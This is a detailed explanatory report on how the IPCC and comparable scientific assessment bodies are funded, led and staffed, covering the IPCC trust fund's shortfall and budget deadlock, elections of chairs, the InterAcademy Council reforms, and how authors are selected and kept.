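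Other donors did not make up the difference the second time. The fund had received nothing from the United States by the middle of 2025, and contributions for the whole year totaled CHF 3.8 million, almost exactly what donors other than the United States and the EU had given in 2024. Several of the European governments that stepped in after 2016 were by then cutting their aid budgets.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC has no membership fee and no treaty of its own, so leaving it means little more than not attending its meetings and not contributing money. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) still listed 195 member countries that March.

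The American withdrawal explains only part of the decline in contributions. They had already fallen much further between 2023 and 2024, when the United States slightly increased its payment. The EU accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that earlier fall. It has tended to pay in large, irregular amounts, so one low year does not show that it has lost interest, but the IPCC still lost two big sources of income in consecutive years. Inside Climate News reported that the trust fund's value had fallen by roughly 30%, partly because of the loss of US money.

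### How long the money lasts

In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) secretariat showed governments what would happen to the fund under different assumptions. The arithmetic is the same as for a household bank account:

balance at the end of the year = balance at the start + contributions − spending

The fund began 2026 with CHF 14.7 million. Suppose that donors go on giving CHF 3.8 million a year, as in 2025, and that the IPCC carries out its plans in full, at the lower cost that past experience suggests. The balances are then:

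- 2026: 14.7 + 3.8 − 8.8 = CHF 9.7 million
- 2027: 9.7 + 3.8 − 9.8 = CHF 3.7 million
- 2028: 3.7 + 3.8 − 7.6 = −CHF 0.1 million

The fund would therefore be empty by the end of 2028, before the synthesis report due in 2029. The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million in reserve to pay for an orderly closure, and the balance would fall below that level in the second half of 2027.

The secretariat also worked out two levels of cuts. The table shows the fund's year-end balances, in millions of francs, if contributions stay at CHF 3.8 million.

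| End of year | No cuts | "Significant" cuts | "Severe" cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 2027 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2029 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |

The IPCC's "significant" cuts would save CHF 6.7 million over the four years. From 2027, the plenaries, the main author meetings and one bureau session a year would stay in person, and most other meetings would move online. Editors and translators would work only on the summaries and glossaries, not the full reports. The IPCC would also print far fewer copies, halve its support for the co-chairs and for the emissions software, and leave a secretariat post vacant. These savings would let the IPCC finish the seventh assessment, but by the end of 2028 its fund would have used part of its closing-down reserve and would have little left for the eighth.

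"Severe" cuts would save CHF 15.5 million, and the balance would start to grow again in 2027. Every meeting would be online. The IPCC would not edit, translate or print any of the cycle's reports, and would stop paying for the emissions software and for support to the co-chairs.

This last option balances the budget by giving up most of what the fund is for. Delegates from rich countries could still join a plenary online, but those from countries with poor internet connections might be unable to take part, as happened to many African governments in December 2026. Officials who do not read English would have to wait for someone else to translate the summary. The report might be just as accurate, but fewer governments would have helped produce it, so fewer might trust it.

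The amounts needed to avoid this are small for governments. With contributions of CHF 5.8 million a year, the IPCC could carry out its full plans to 2029 and keep its reserve. The shortfall is CHF 2 million a year, close to what the United States alone paid in 2016. With the "significant" cuts, the shortfall would be CHF 0.3 million. Both figures assume that the IPCC spends its savings down to the reserve. Contributions would have to more than double to cover each year's spending without drawing on its savings.

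Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Inside Climate News in the spring that there should be enough money to complete the cycle's reports, with risks in some "worst-case" scenarios. But in the secretariat's projection, the fund runs out if donors repeat their 2025 contributions and the IPCC makes no cuts, which is not an extreme scenario. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, told the Bangkok session that spending had exceeded contributions for the past few years. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* adds that quarrelsome meetings worsen the financial strain because they tend to run over. An extra day of plenary costs CHF 70,000 at the IPCC's standard rates.

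In June 2026 Ermira Fida, the IPCC's deputy secretary, told climate negotiators in Bonn that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. The shortfall was probably less serious than it sounds, because donors tend to pay late in the year and the budget is always larger than the spending. If governments approved about the CHF 12.1 million proposed at Lima, 19% is CHF 2.3 million, roughly twice what had arrived by the end of June 2025. Funding may therefore turn out better in 2026 than in 2025, though a single half-year figure is limited evidence.

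### Money that nobody may spend

The immediate crisis in late 2026 arose because governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October failed to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle. The secretariat still held money, but from 1 January 2027 it would have had no authority to spend it.

An approved budget is both a forecast and permission to spend. The secretariat works for the member governments and may sign contracts and buy tickets only for what they have authorised. The IPCC's financial procedures (IPCC, 2011) set the financial period as the calendar year and defer to the WMO's financial rules on anything they do not cover. IPBES, the IPCC's sister body for biodiversity, stated the principle in its draft rules, under which the plenary would adopt a budget by consensus before the period began, giving the secretary authority to take on financial commitments. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate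 to the IPCC, wrote in a post quoted by Carbon Brief that without a budget the secretariat could not use its money even for everyday work, let alone for plenaries or in-person authors' meetings.

The timetable dispute spread to the budget because the budget is largely a list of meetings planned for particular years. In the figures prepared for Lima, spending on authors' and experts' meetings falls from CHF 5.1 million in 2027 to CHF 1.3 million in 2028, while spending on plenaries and other governing meetings rises from CHF 2.4 million to CHF 3.2 million. Those figures fit a cycle in which authors finish their work and governments approve reports in 2028, so a government that wants two of the reports in 2029 has reason to object. Templeton and Wilkins recorded that Saudi Arabia had already warned in Bangkok that putting off the timeline risked leaving the budget unapproved.

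The IPCC had once got through a similar gap without trouble. In December 2024 its then secretary wrote to governments that the secretariat would use a provisional 2025 budget, dating from the previous January, until the panel met in February (Mokssit, 2024). There was also a forecast for 2027, but the secretariat had asked the Lima session only to take note of it. By the autumn of 2026 the budget had become part of the timetable dispute, so treating an old forecast as a formality would have been much harder.

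In November, scientists working on the new reports warned about funding and the missing timetable in an open letter, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). At the online session in early December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027. Carbon Brief reported that Skea called it a "severe compromise" that avoided a "precipice".

The IPCC's press release was more positive, announcing that work could continue on all the planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that this was "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief also heard that the decision covers work only up to the next plenary, in March. If so, governments have agreed to about three more months of work, and anyone who wants to use the budget as leverage over the timetable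 can do so again then.

### Treaty dues, the UN budget and IARC

The older bodies have mostly avoided asking for voluntary contributions every year. The parties to the Montreal Protocol divide the cost of its secretariat and meetings according to the UN scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income, and no party's share exceeds 22%. In the early 2020s the treaty's trust fund had an annual budget of roughly $5–6 million. A smaller fund serves the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention. The money helps experts from developing countries attend panel meetings. Other experts depend on their employers, as IPCC authors do, and NOAA does much of the coordinating for the scientific panel.

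A third ozone fund, the Multilateral Fund, is far larger. It pays for developing countries to replace the chemicals that the treaty controls, and the parties agreed to provide it with $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund does not finance the assessments, but it gives developing countries a practical reason to care about the treaty and the decisions that the assessments inform, and the IPCC offers no comparable incentive.

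Fixed shares make income more predictable but do not force parties to pay. The treaty has no real penalty for a party in arrears, and the sums parties approve can fall behind costs. Assessed dues have not kept the treaty out of financial difficulty, as the Ozone Secretariat's 2026 options for cutting costs show.

UNSCEAR, the radiation committee, depends on the UN budget through UNEP. This funding has kept it going for seventy years, but for long periods there was very little of it. In the 2000s its secretariat had a single professional post to support a committee of 21 countries. The committee warned the General Assembly that this left it seriously vulnerable, since the work would suffer whenever that one person was ill, busy or leaving. The second volume of its 2008 report came out only in 2011. UNEP later added another professional post, and the Assembly enlarged the committee to 27 members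 in 2011 and to 31 in 2021. UNSCEAR suffered because it was a very small item in a large organisation's budget and nobody with influence over that budget urgently needed its next report, not because any donor withdrew.

IARC, the cancer agency, has the most comfortable funding of the three. Its roughly thirty participating states each pay an annual contribution, with part of the total divided equally and part according to ability to pay. The regular budget in the early 2020s was a little over €20 million a year, so an average member paid around €700,000, several times what most donors give the IPCC. But that money funds a whole research agency, and the Monographs are one of its programmes.

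The Monographs also receive a grant from the US National Cancer Institute, which is easier to attack than the members' dues. A grant can lapse in an ordinary budget round, whereas a government that wanted to stop paying dues would have to leave the agency, which would cause diplomatic trouble. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Two years later Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the US House science committee, wrote to IARC's director about how it had reached that finding and raised the question of whether American funding should continue. The Monographs continued after the letter.

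### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. The office studied subjects that committees asked about, from nuclear war to farm chemicals, and completed some 750 reports and other studies. It had stronger safeguards than most advisory bodies, with a job defined by statute and a board split equally between senators and representatives and between Democrats and Republicans.

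In November 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress and promised to cut its operating costs. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of what Congress spent on its own operations, so abolishing it would save little money but would be a visible sacrifice. Some Republicans had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when its reports cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence. Others complained that a typical study took well over a year, by which time Congress had often moved on.

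Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led the attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The House voted to keep some of its work going within the Library of Congress, but the final spending bill did not include this, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no money. Since 2002 Congress has obtained some technology assessments from its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office.

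A single payer can close a body quickly, since one decision is enough. Depending on Congress alone was dangerous for OTA because Congress could pass laws without OTA's reports, even though they were useful and widely admired. Congress is also the only funder of the Congressional Budget Office, which it founded two years after OTA and has kept ever since, even though that office regularly annoys both parties. The law requires the budget office to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, so members would miss it within days.

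### What protects a body and what buys time

Having many donors helps only if some of them are willing to give more when another stops. Donors did this for the IPCC in 2017, but they did not rescue it in 2025, when its list of donors was similar. The number of donors also overstates the IPCC's security, because most give so little that doubling their payments would not make up for the loss of United States funding. A body in this position is better off knowing which two or three governments would step in, and with how much, than adding ten small contributors.

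Assessed dues offer better protection than voluntary contributions, mainly because a government that stops paying them falls into arrears or has to withdraw from the treaty or organisation, and either step attracts attention. The ozone treaty and IARC have both benefited from this. Dues are less effective against slow erosion, since members can hold the total flat for years while costs rise. They also would not have helped the IPCC in October 2026, when the difficulty was getting permission to spend.

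The IPCC has not adopted anything like assessed dues. When its plenary revised the financial procedures in 2011, it left the clauses on contributions and a working reserve undecided, and it postponed them again in 2012 (IPCC, 2018). The secretariat now tries to protect CHF 5 million, an indicative figure for the cost of winding up.

A large financial reserve lets a body finish a report after a donor leaves and gives its secretariat time to look for other donors. At the start of 2026 the IPCC had enough to cover about a year and a half of planned spending with no new income, which is a large reserve for a body of its kind. The Montreal Protocol's parties keep a working reserve of only 15% of a year's budget. A large reserve can also hide a shortfall. The IPCC was already spending more than it received in 2024, but it could pay its bills, so governments had little reason to treat the shortfall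 as urgent until two years later. A reserve is also useless when the governments that own it cannot agree on a budget. In that case, a body needs a standing rule that extends the previous year's budget until governments adopt a new one, which is roughly what the secretariat did informally in December 2024.

Support in kind spreads the cost among people who do not appear in the accounts, and a host government can keep paying its own staff during a dispute in the plenary. The risk is that each form of support usually depends on one provider. In February 2025 NASA ended the contract for the American staff of the support unit for the IPCC's Working Group III, whose co-chairs come from the United States and Malaysia. This was unrelated to the trust fund's deficit. The Malaysian side of the unit continued, with CHF 0.9 million set aside for it in the IPCC's revised 2025 budget. That money came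 from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and from payments the United States made in 2023 and 2024.

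## Chairs, secretariats and terms of office

The IPCC elects all its scientific leaders at one session per assessment cycle, and most of their support staff change at about the same time. Some leaders of the ozone panels have served for well over a decade. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, changes its chair every few years but has a small permanent staff. All three have faced vacancies, resignations or fights over a post, which gives some idea of how much each depends on particular people.

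### Who decides what in the IPCC

Governments decide on budgets, outlines and dates in the plenary, and the table shows what they leave to others. It draws on the terms of reference that the IPCC (2011) adopted for its bureau and on the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies.

| Post | Who fills it | Main tasks and powers |
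|---|---|---|
| Chair | Plenary, by election | Runs plenaries, leads the synthesis report, speaks for the IPCC; may settle an urgent matter if the executive committee cannot agree |
| Working group co-chairs | Plenary, by election, two per group | Lead the drafting, review and completion of their group's report |
| Bureau | Plenary, by election | Agrees the lists of authors and review editors, advises the plenary on science, names an acting chair if the post falls vacant |
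| Secretary | WMO and UNEP, by appointment | Organises plenaries, manages the budget and website, arranges support for scientists from poorer countries |
| Technical support unit | Host country, under its co-chair | Organises authors' meetings, compiles and edits drafts, coordinates the review |

The chair represents the IPCC publicly, but the co-chairs have more control over what a report contains. Each pair has one member from a developed country and one from a developing country, which guarantees developing countries a role in leading every report but not an equal say in it. The InterAcademy Council found that a support unit, with the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, worked under the co-chair whose country paid for it, and that this co-chair generally had more influence.

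The cost of a unit probably also deters some governments from nominating co-chairs. The election rules in IPCC (2022) call for at least one co-chair in each working group to come from a country that is ready to host its unit. In 2023 the Dutch and American candidates for the developed-country posts in Working Groups II and III ran unopposed, while nine people competed for the two developing-country posts. Other bargains that governments made beforehand may also explain the lack of competition for the developed-country posts.

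For the seventh cycle, Singapore and Malaysia each share a unit with a developed-country partner, which gave Working Group III some protection when NASA ended the contract for the group's American staff in February 2025. NASA also prevented Katherine Calvin, its chief scientist and the group's American co-chair, from attending that month's plenary.

### How governments elect the leaders

Only governments can nominate candidates. Each government has one secret vote, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. If nobody gets a majority, the top two go to a run-off. Governments elect the chair first, then the three vice-chairs, then the co-chairs and finally the working groups' vice-chairs.

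Regional quotas make this much more complicated. Apart from the chair, who does not represent a region, the bureau has eight members from Europe, seven from Africa, six from Asia and four from each of three other regions. Every region must also have someone in each working group's leadership and on the executive committee. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop out.

*Summary of the 59th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and Gutiérrez, 2023) describes the panel's elections in Nairobi in July 2023. The secretary had expected about 30 rounds of voting, but there were more than 45, and each took at least an hour because staff had to print new ballot papers. Debra Roberts of South Africa, a former co-chair, lost a run-off for vice-chair to Ladislaus Chang'a of Tanzania. She then could not stand for the last vice-chair post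 because Africa already had a vice-chair. North America, Central America and the Caribbean nominated nobody for their seat in Working Group III.

The session ended at 12:55 on the Saturday morning, after many delegates from developing countries had left to catch flights. More than 150 governments voted in the early rounds, but only about 80 voted in the last ones. The quorum is 98 governments, according to a briefing note (IPCC, 2023). It is based on governments present at the session rather than votes cast, so the low turnout did not by itself invalidate the results.

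The quotas spread posts effectively across regions, but they do nothing to increase the number of women, because the rules only ask governments to consider gender balance. The number of women in the twelve most senior posts fell from four to three. The quotas also do not ensure that candidates can run a large scientific project. The InterAcademy Council noted that the process had nevertheless generally produced talented co-chairs, although it could not fully explain how.

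### From Bolin to Skea

| Chair | Country | Took office | Final vote | Earlier IPCC post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert Bolin | Sweden | 1988 | – | None |
| Robert Watson | United States | 1997 | – | Working group co-chair |
| Rajendra Pachauri | India | 2002 | 76–49, with 7 for a third candidate | Vice-chair |
| Ismail El Gizouli (acting) | Sudan | February 2015 | Chosen by the bureau | Vice-chair |
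| Hoesung Lee | South Korea | October 2015 | 78–56 | Vice-chair |
| Jim Skea | United Kingdom | July 2023 | 90–69 | Working group co-chair |

Bolin's departure was the smoothest because governments elected Watson in 1996 but Bolin stayed until the following year, which gave Watson time to prepare. Under the present rules, a new chair has no such period and takes over when the session that elected him or her closes.

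Watson wanted a second term in 2002. In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced immediately. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and released it two weeks before the vote. By then India had nominated Pachauri, an engineer and economist who ran an energy research institute in New Delhi. Lewis (2002) reported that no other country had named a candidate by the March deadline.

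The United States declined to renominate Watson, so European and other industrialised countries nominated him instead. According to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), Britain tried at the last minute to have Watson and Pachauri share the post, but the United States, Japan and developing countries rejected the idea. Pachauri then won easily. The IPCC (2002) announced the next day that Watson had promised to support his successor.

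It is uncertain how much ExxonMobil had to do with it. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) described oil and electricity lobbyists working with OPEC countries in Geneva, but NRDC was campaigning against the administration. According to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*, the head of the US delegation told reporters that he gave no weight to any such campaign and that developing countries deserved their turn. Delegates gave Physics Today the less flattering explanation that the IPCC would have less influence in Washington without an American chair.

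The United States had only one vote out of 132, and Watson would have lost even with the seven votes that went to the third candidate, José Goldemberg of Brazil. Developing countries had their own reasons to want the first chair from a developing country. American opposition probably mattered most before the ballot, when it left Watson, the sitting chair, without his own government's nomination. The current rules would make a nomination like the European one harder, because they ask governments not to nominate foreigners without the consent of the candidate's own government.

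The IPCC's findings did not soften when Pachauri replaced Watson as chair. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". Hundreds of authors had assessed a larger body of evidence, and the chair had little power to change their conclusion.

Pachauri resigned on 24 February 2015, the day a plenary opened in Nairobi. An employee of his institute had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. He wrote in his resignation letter that the IPCC needed its chair's full attention, which he could not give (IISD, 2015). The same day, the bureau chose El Gizouli as acting chair, as the procedures allow (IPCC, 2015). Governments agreed the next day that he should continue (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights for Wednesday, 25 February 2015*, 2015).

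The secretary, Renate Christ, was also attending her last plenary, but the session still completed its business. Governments agreed to keep producing full assessments every five to seven years and settled the leadership structure for the next cycle, which included enlarging the bureau from 31 members to 34 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–27 February 2015*, 2015). El Gizouli served for just over seven months, until the scheduled election in October.

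Pachauri's resignation came at a convenient time, because governments had approved the synthesis report the previous November and his term was nearly over. If he had resigned a year earlier, the IPCC would have lost the person leading the report while authors were still drafting it. The episode still shows the value of deciding in advance who takes over, since delegates spent very little of the session on the succession.

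Lee beat Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a Belgian vice-chair, in a field of six candidates for chair (IPCC, 2015). Carbon Brief's *The IPCC elects a new leadership team* reports that delegates voted on paper after problems with the electronic system. Lee told the Nairobi session in 2023 that the IPCC had begun the cycle with a deficit of CHF 5 million and ended it with a surplus of CHF 20 million. The synthesis report was late under Lee, and Templeton and colleagues thought that his successor, Skea, appealed partly because he was known for keeping strictly to timelines.

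More than three years later, Skea still has no agreed timeline for the working group reports. It would be hard to blame him, because a chair can propose dates and arrange talks but cannot overrule a government. Governments fight hard over who leads the IPCC, but since 2002 its main troubles have had other causes.

### What the InterAcademy Council proposed

The Council delivered its review in August 2010, after errors in the fourth assessment had embarrassed the IPCC. It argued that climate science and public scrutiny had grown enormously while the IPCC's management had hardly changed since 1988. Governments dealt with the Council's proposals on leadership mainly at a plenary in Abu Dhabi in May 2011.

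| Proposal | What governments decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the chair to one assessment | One term, with a possible second if the plenary agrees; no effect on the term then under way | Adopted with an exception |
| Limit working group co-chairs to one assessment | The same rule, extended to the IPCC's vice-chairs | Adopted with an exception |
| Set formal qualifications for all bureau members | "Appropriate" scientific and technical qualifications and relevant experience | Adopted in vague terms |
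| Create an executive committee with three independent members | A committee made up entirely of the IPCC's own elected leaders, with staff as advisers | Altered |
| Elect an executive director for one assessment | The head of the secretariat remains an appointed official with largely the same functions | Refused |

The Council had not assessed individuals, but the term limit clearly had a bearing on Pachauri, whom governments had re-elected in 2008 and who stayed in office after the report. According to *Fresh leadership is urged for UN's climate assessment panel* (Kramer, 2010), when reporters asked whether he would resign, he said he would wait for governments to consider the report and pointed out that they had elected him to lead the fifth assessment.

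The Council had objected that twelve years was too long for one person to chair in such a fast-moving and disputed field. But a limit of one assessment lets a chair serve for as long as the assessment takes. Lee's single term lasted almost eight years because the cycle ran long, and if the seventh assessment is delayed further, Skea and the co-chairs will stay longer too.

Governments accepted the need for an executive committee but not the Council's proposal to include independent members. An informal "Executive Team" had met monthly since before the review, but it had no authority, and others sometimes ignored or reversed its decisions. The new committee has a formal mandate to handle urgent matters and oversee the response to possible errors. Its twelve full members are the chair, three vice-chairs and eight co-chairs. The Council had wanted three independent members, at least some from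 outside climate science, to make the committee more credible. It had also suggested letting the committee make modest changes to a report's scope, but the mandate does not include that power.

Appointing an executive director would have been the biggest change. The Council noted that organisations with a part-time chair often have a full-time chief executive, but that the IPCC's secretary lacked the autonomy and standing for that role. It wanted a senior scientist, equal in rank to the co-chairs, who could speak for the IPCC. Governments answered that an appointed head was "in keeping with UN practice", and the IPCC's own summary of the reforms gives the same reason. Governments may also have been reluctant to create a rival to the co-chairs or another contested post.

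The BBC's *Climate panel signs off reforms* concluded that governments had tidied up the existing processes instead of reshaping the organisation. That seems fair for the leadership reforms, where governments accepted limits on individual leaders but declined proposals to share authority with outsiders or a full-time official.

### When the support staff leave

The staff of the technical support units hold most of the practical knowledge of how to produce an IPCC report. They know which authors deliver on time, how a figure was produced and why a paragraph was cut from a chapter. A unit normally closes at the end of a cycle, and a new one opens in whichever country has won the co-chair's post. The table shows the main host countries.

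| Unit | Fifth cycle | Sixth cycle | Seventh cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | Switzerland | France | France |
| Working Group II | United States | Germany, South Africa | Netherlands, Singapore |
| Working Group III | Germany | United Kingdom, India | United States, Malaysia |
| Emissions task force | Japan | Japan | Japan |

In the winter of 2009–10, newspapers reported that the IPCC's fourth assessment had a wrong date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC took more than a month to issue a statement, which did not make clear whether there had been a mistake. Its leaders told the InterAcademy Council that the secretariat's senior communications post was vacant and that contact had broken down with the fourth assessment's working groups and support units, which had already disbanded.

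The secretariat, which had ten staff at the time, was the only part of the assessment body that stayed active between reports. It could organise a meeting or pay for a flight, but it had not worked on the chapter containing the glacier error. Under the current election rules, the outgoing bureau should stay for about a year after an assessment is complete. It stayed for eleven months after the fifth assessment and four after the sixth. Even a full year would not have been enough for the glacier error, which became a public scandal more than two years after the report came out.

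There is still a good case for turnover. New co-chairs bring different disciplines and contacts, and a scientist who has spent seven years defending a report may not be the best person to reconsider its approach. Few people could afford to serve longer, since the IPCC does not pay its co-chairs. Even before the term limit, most co-chairs served only one term.

The IPCC also loses less experience at the top than one would expect from its rules, because the term limit applies to each office separately and people move between offices. Lee and Skea were already on the bureau in 2010, Lee as a vice-chair of the IPCC and Skea as a vice-chair of Working Group III. Abdalah Mokssit of Morocco, also a member of that bureau, later became the IPCC's secretary. Ramón Pichs-Madruga of Cuba, then a co-chair, became a vice-chair in 2023.

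Support staff have no comparable way to stay on from one cycle to the next. A new host may hire a few of them, but most would have to change country and employer. Japan's unit for the emissions task force has avoided the problem by staying in the same institute since 1999. The working groups could more cheaply keep two or three people from the old unit for the first couple of years of the next cycle, but the old host would then have to pay for staff who no longer serve its own co-chair.

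### Long service on the ozone panels

The ozone treaty's scientific panel has gone furthest in keeping the same co-chairs from one assessment to the next. Watson and Daniel Albritton, of the US agency NOAA, co-chaired its assessments of 1991, 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2006. Watson therefore stayed in the role for years after governments had removed him from the leadership of another global assessment. Paul Newman of NASA and John Pyle of the University of Cambridge co-chaired the next four assessments, up to 2022.

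Other co-chairs served alongside them, including scientists from South Africa, Togo and Rwanda. Having several co-chairs also protects the panel against the sudden loss of one. When Gérard Mégie, a French co-chair, died in 2004, between two assessments, the remaining three completed the next one.

This stability may help explain the panel's good record on deadlines, though a firm treaty date and a politically easier subject would help under any leadership. It also gives a few people a lot of influence over who takes part and which questions get attention. The panel has always had at least one co-chair from an American government agency, so it relies on US support, which its international membership tends to make less obvious.

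Some co-chairs of the treaty's technology and economics panel served for about twenty years. In 2012 the parties limited each appointment to four years but allowed renewals. They can now replace someone without waiting for a resignation, or keep someone who is doing well. This seems a better compromise than the IPCC's, where everyone's term ends together.

### UNSCEAR's small secretariat

UNSCEAR changes its chair regularly but keeps a standing secretariat in Vienna. Each member country sends a scientist as its representative, and the representatives elect a chair and other officers from among themselves, usually for two annual sessions. The secretariat collects data and works with consultants who draft the scientific reports. No chair serves long enough to dominate the committee, and each new one takes over work already under way.

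The arrangement depends on the secretariat, so it worked badly in the 2000s, when the secretariat had only one professional post. The committee is supposed to meet every year but held no session in 2002 or 2009. Money was also short, so staffing may not have been the only cause.

UNEP's later decision to fund a second professional helped when the secretary's post fell vacant. Malcolm Crick, secretary since 2005, left in 2018, and it took about a year to replace him. His deputy ran the secretariat in the meantime, and the committee held its 2019 session as usual.

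## How authors are chosen, kept and checked for conflicts of interest

When Pachauri resigned as IPCC chair in 2015, the panel found an acting chair within a day. Its authors would be much harder to replace, because there are hundreds of them, they work unpaid, and each knows a subject that few others on the team could take over. The bureau has to choose people governments will trust and then keep them working for about four years.

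### From nomination to appointment

The IPCC looks for authors after governments have agreed the outlines, which show what expertise each chapter needs. On 7 March 2025 it asked governments, observer organisations and its own bureau members to nominate authors for the seventh report (IPCC, 2025). An expert usually applies to a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or weather service. The focal point forwards only some of the applications (Tandon, 2025), so a ministry can screen out experts before the IPCC sees their names.

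The bureau then chooses among the nominees with help from the technical support units. For the seventh report, it appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominations (18%), according to the IPCC, compared with 721 from 2,858 (25%) for the sixth. Besides expertise, it considers region, gender and career stage, and it wants both newcomers and previous authors. In *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues describe this as a negotiation in which selectors sometimes also turn to people they know. Governments expect their own region to be represented, and a mixed team is easier to defend against charges of bias.

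Observer organisations, which include universities and scientific societies, can nominate authors when a government will not. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped federal scientists from working on the seventh report, so American universities and the American Geophysical Union organised nominations. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily that December, Skea said US philanthropies had paid for nearly 50 American authors to attend the authors' first meeting. The seventh report has 55 American authors, compared with 74 for the sixth. The loss of federal expertise has been greater. NOAA had eight authors on the sixth report and has one on the seventh, who has since retired.

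### Counting the authors from poorer countries

| | Fifth report | Sixth report | Seventh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors appointed | 831 | 721 | 664 |
| From developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC's count) | – | 44% | 51% |
| From the Global South (researchers' and journalists' counts) | 31% | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 21% | 33% | 46% |

Every row on diversity shows a clear rise, but the two measures of geography differ by nine points. Tandon found that 280 authors, or 42%, work at institutions in the Global South. Counted by citizenship, the share is half, close to the IPCC's figure. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Saudi Arabia, unlike the Global South as a whole, has more authors by institution (thirteen) than by citizenship (five). A Kenyan scientist in London may know East Africa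 well, but has access to a British university's library and a short trip to most meetings. Counting by citizenship therefore makes the IPCC look more open to poorer countries than counting by institution does.

Neither measure includes contributing authors, whom chapter teams recruit informally. Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) found in *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* that Africans made up 9% of that group's appointed authors and review editors but only 2% of its contributing authors. The shares for Europeans were 39% and 53%. When a team needs help quickly, its members evidently ask people they already know, which partly undoes the balance the bureau worked for.

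Appointment also doesn't guarantee much influence. O'Reilly and her colleagues attended twelve authors' meetings during the sixth cycle and conducted more than 200 interviews. One African author had to fly to another city in her own country to apply for an Indian visa but didn't get one, so she missed the Delhi meeting. She struggled to catch up and joined the next meeting online by repeatedly buying data for her phone. A colleague from her university got an Indian visa but had to turn back at Frankfurt because he had no transit visa. Some authors from poor countries stayed in cheaper hotels and missed the conversations over breakfast or in the bar where colleagues settled many issues.

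O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the views of established white men from Europe and America often ended up over-represented in the text. They relied on interviews and observation and did not trace who wrote which findings, so it is hard to say how over-represented those views were. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (2024), written by former support staff, also includes balanced representation among its three main concerns and recommends more training and fewer barriers for authors from the Global South.

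### Why experts say yes, and why some disappear

Status is one reason researchers agree to become authors. One told O'Reilly's team that "my university president now knows who I am". Authors also travel, meet the leading people in their field, and often publish papers with their chapter colleagues afterwards. Most of them think the work matters. The nine contributors interviewed for *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) saw their task as making governments grasp the science as well as summarising it. This motive could weaken, because several were troubled that governments did so little with the reports, and some researchers outside the study have argued that scientists should stop producing them. The sample is tiny, though, and hardly typical, since four of the nine had worked on all six assessments.

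Some American and European universities reduce teaching for staff who serve as authors, but many employers elsewhere give no time off. Within a chapter, a few people may do most of the writing. One coordinating lead author told O'Reilly's team that some colleagues "did zero work", including well-known scientists used to having junior researchers do it for them. Early-career "chapter scientists", who look after references and files, sometimes did the writing instead. One wrote a large part of a chapter without becoming a lead author.

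Connors and colleagues surveyed the 234 authors and review editors of the Working Group I report, and 152 replied. The bureau had chosen the authors in January 2018, and some were still checking proofs in July 2022. Many respondents described exhaustion, made worse by the pandemic, which added three months to the schedule and moved meetings to the middle of the night for some. One lead author from South America doubted on some days that it was possible to carry on. Authors who gave up probably did not reply, so the survey may understate the problem. The IPCC can replace an author who never contributes, usually with someone of similar expertise from the same region, but it has no settled practice for one who gradually stops contributing after two years.

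Volunteer authors have some power because nobody can order them to write. O'Reilly and her colleagues heard of a group of authors who stopped work for several months because they thought the dismissal of a support unit member was unfair. They returned on condition that the person responsible for the dismissal would not interfere in the report.

Other bodies ask less of each expert. An IARC working group drafts its text over some months, meets in Lyon for about eight days and then dissolves, and the next volume has a new group. UNSCEAR gives much of the drafting to consultants. Neither body has to hold a team of hundreds together for years, but their reports cover a much narrower range of subjects than an IPCC report does.

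### More papers for each author

About 100 people wrote the first IPCC assessment, while the six reports of the sixth cycle took almost 1,000, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Much of that growth came from adding reports. Within Working Group I, the number of lead authors has stopped rising, but the work has not:

| Working Group I | Fourth report (2007) | Fifth report (2013) | Sixth report (2021) |
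|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authors, including coordinating ones | About 150 | 209 | 198 |
| Review comments | About 30,000 | About 55,000 | About 78,000 |
| Comments per lead author | 200 | 260 | 390 |

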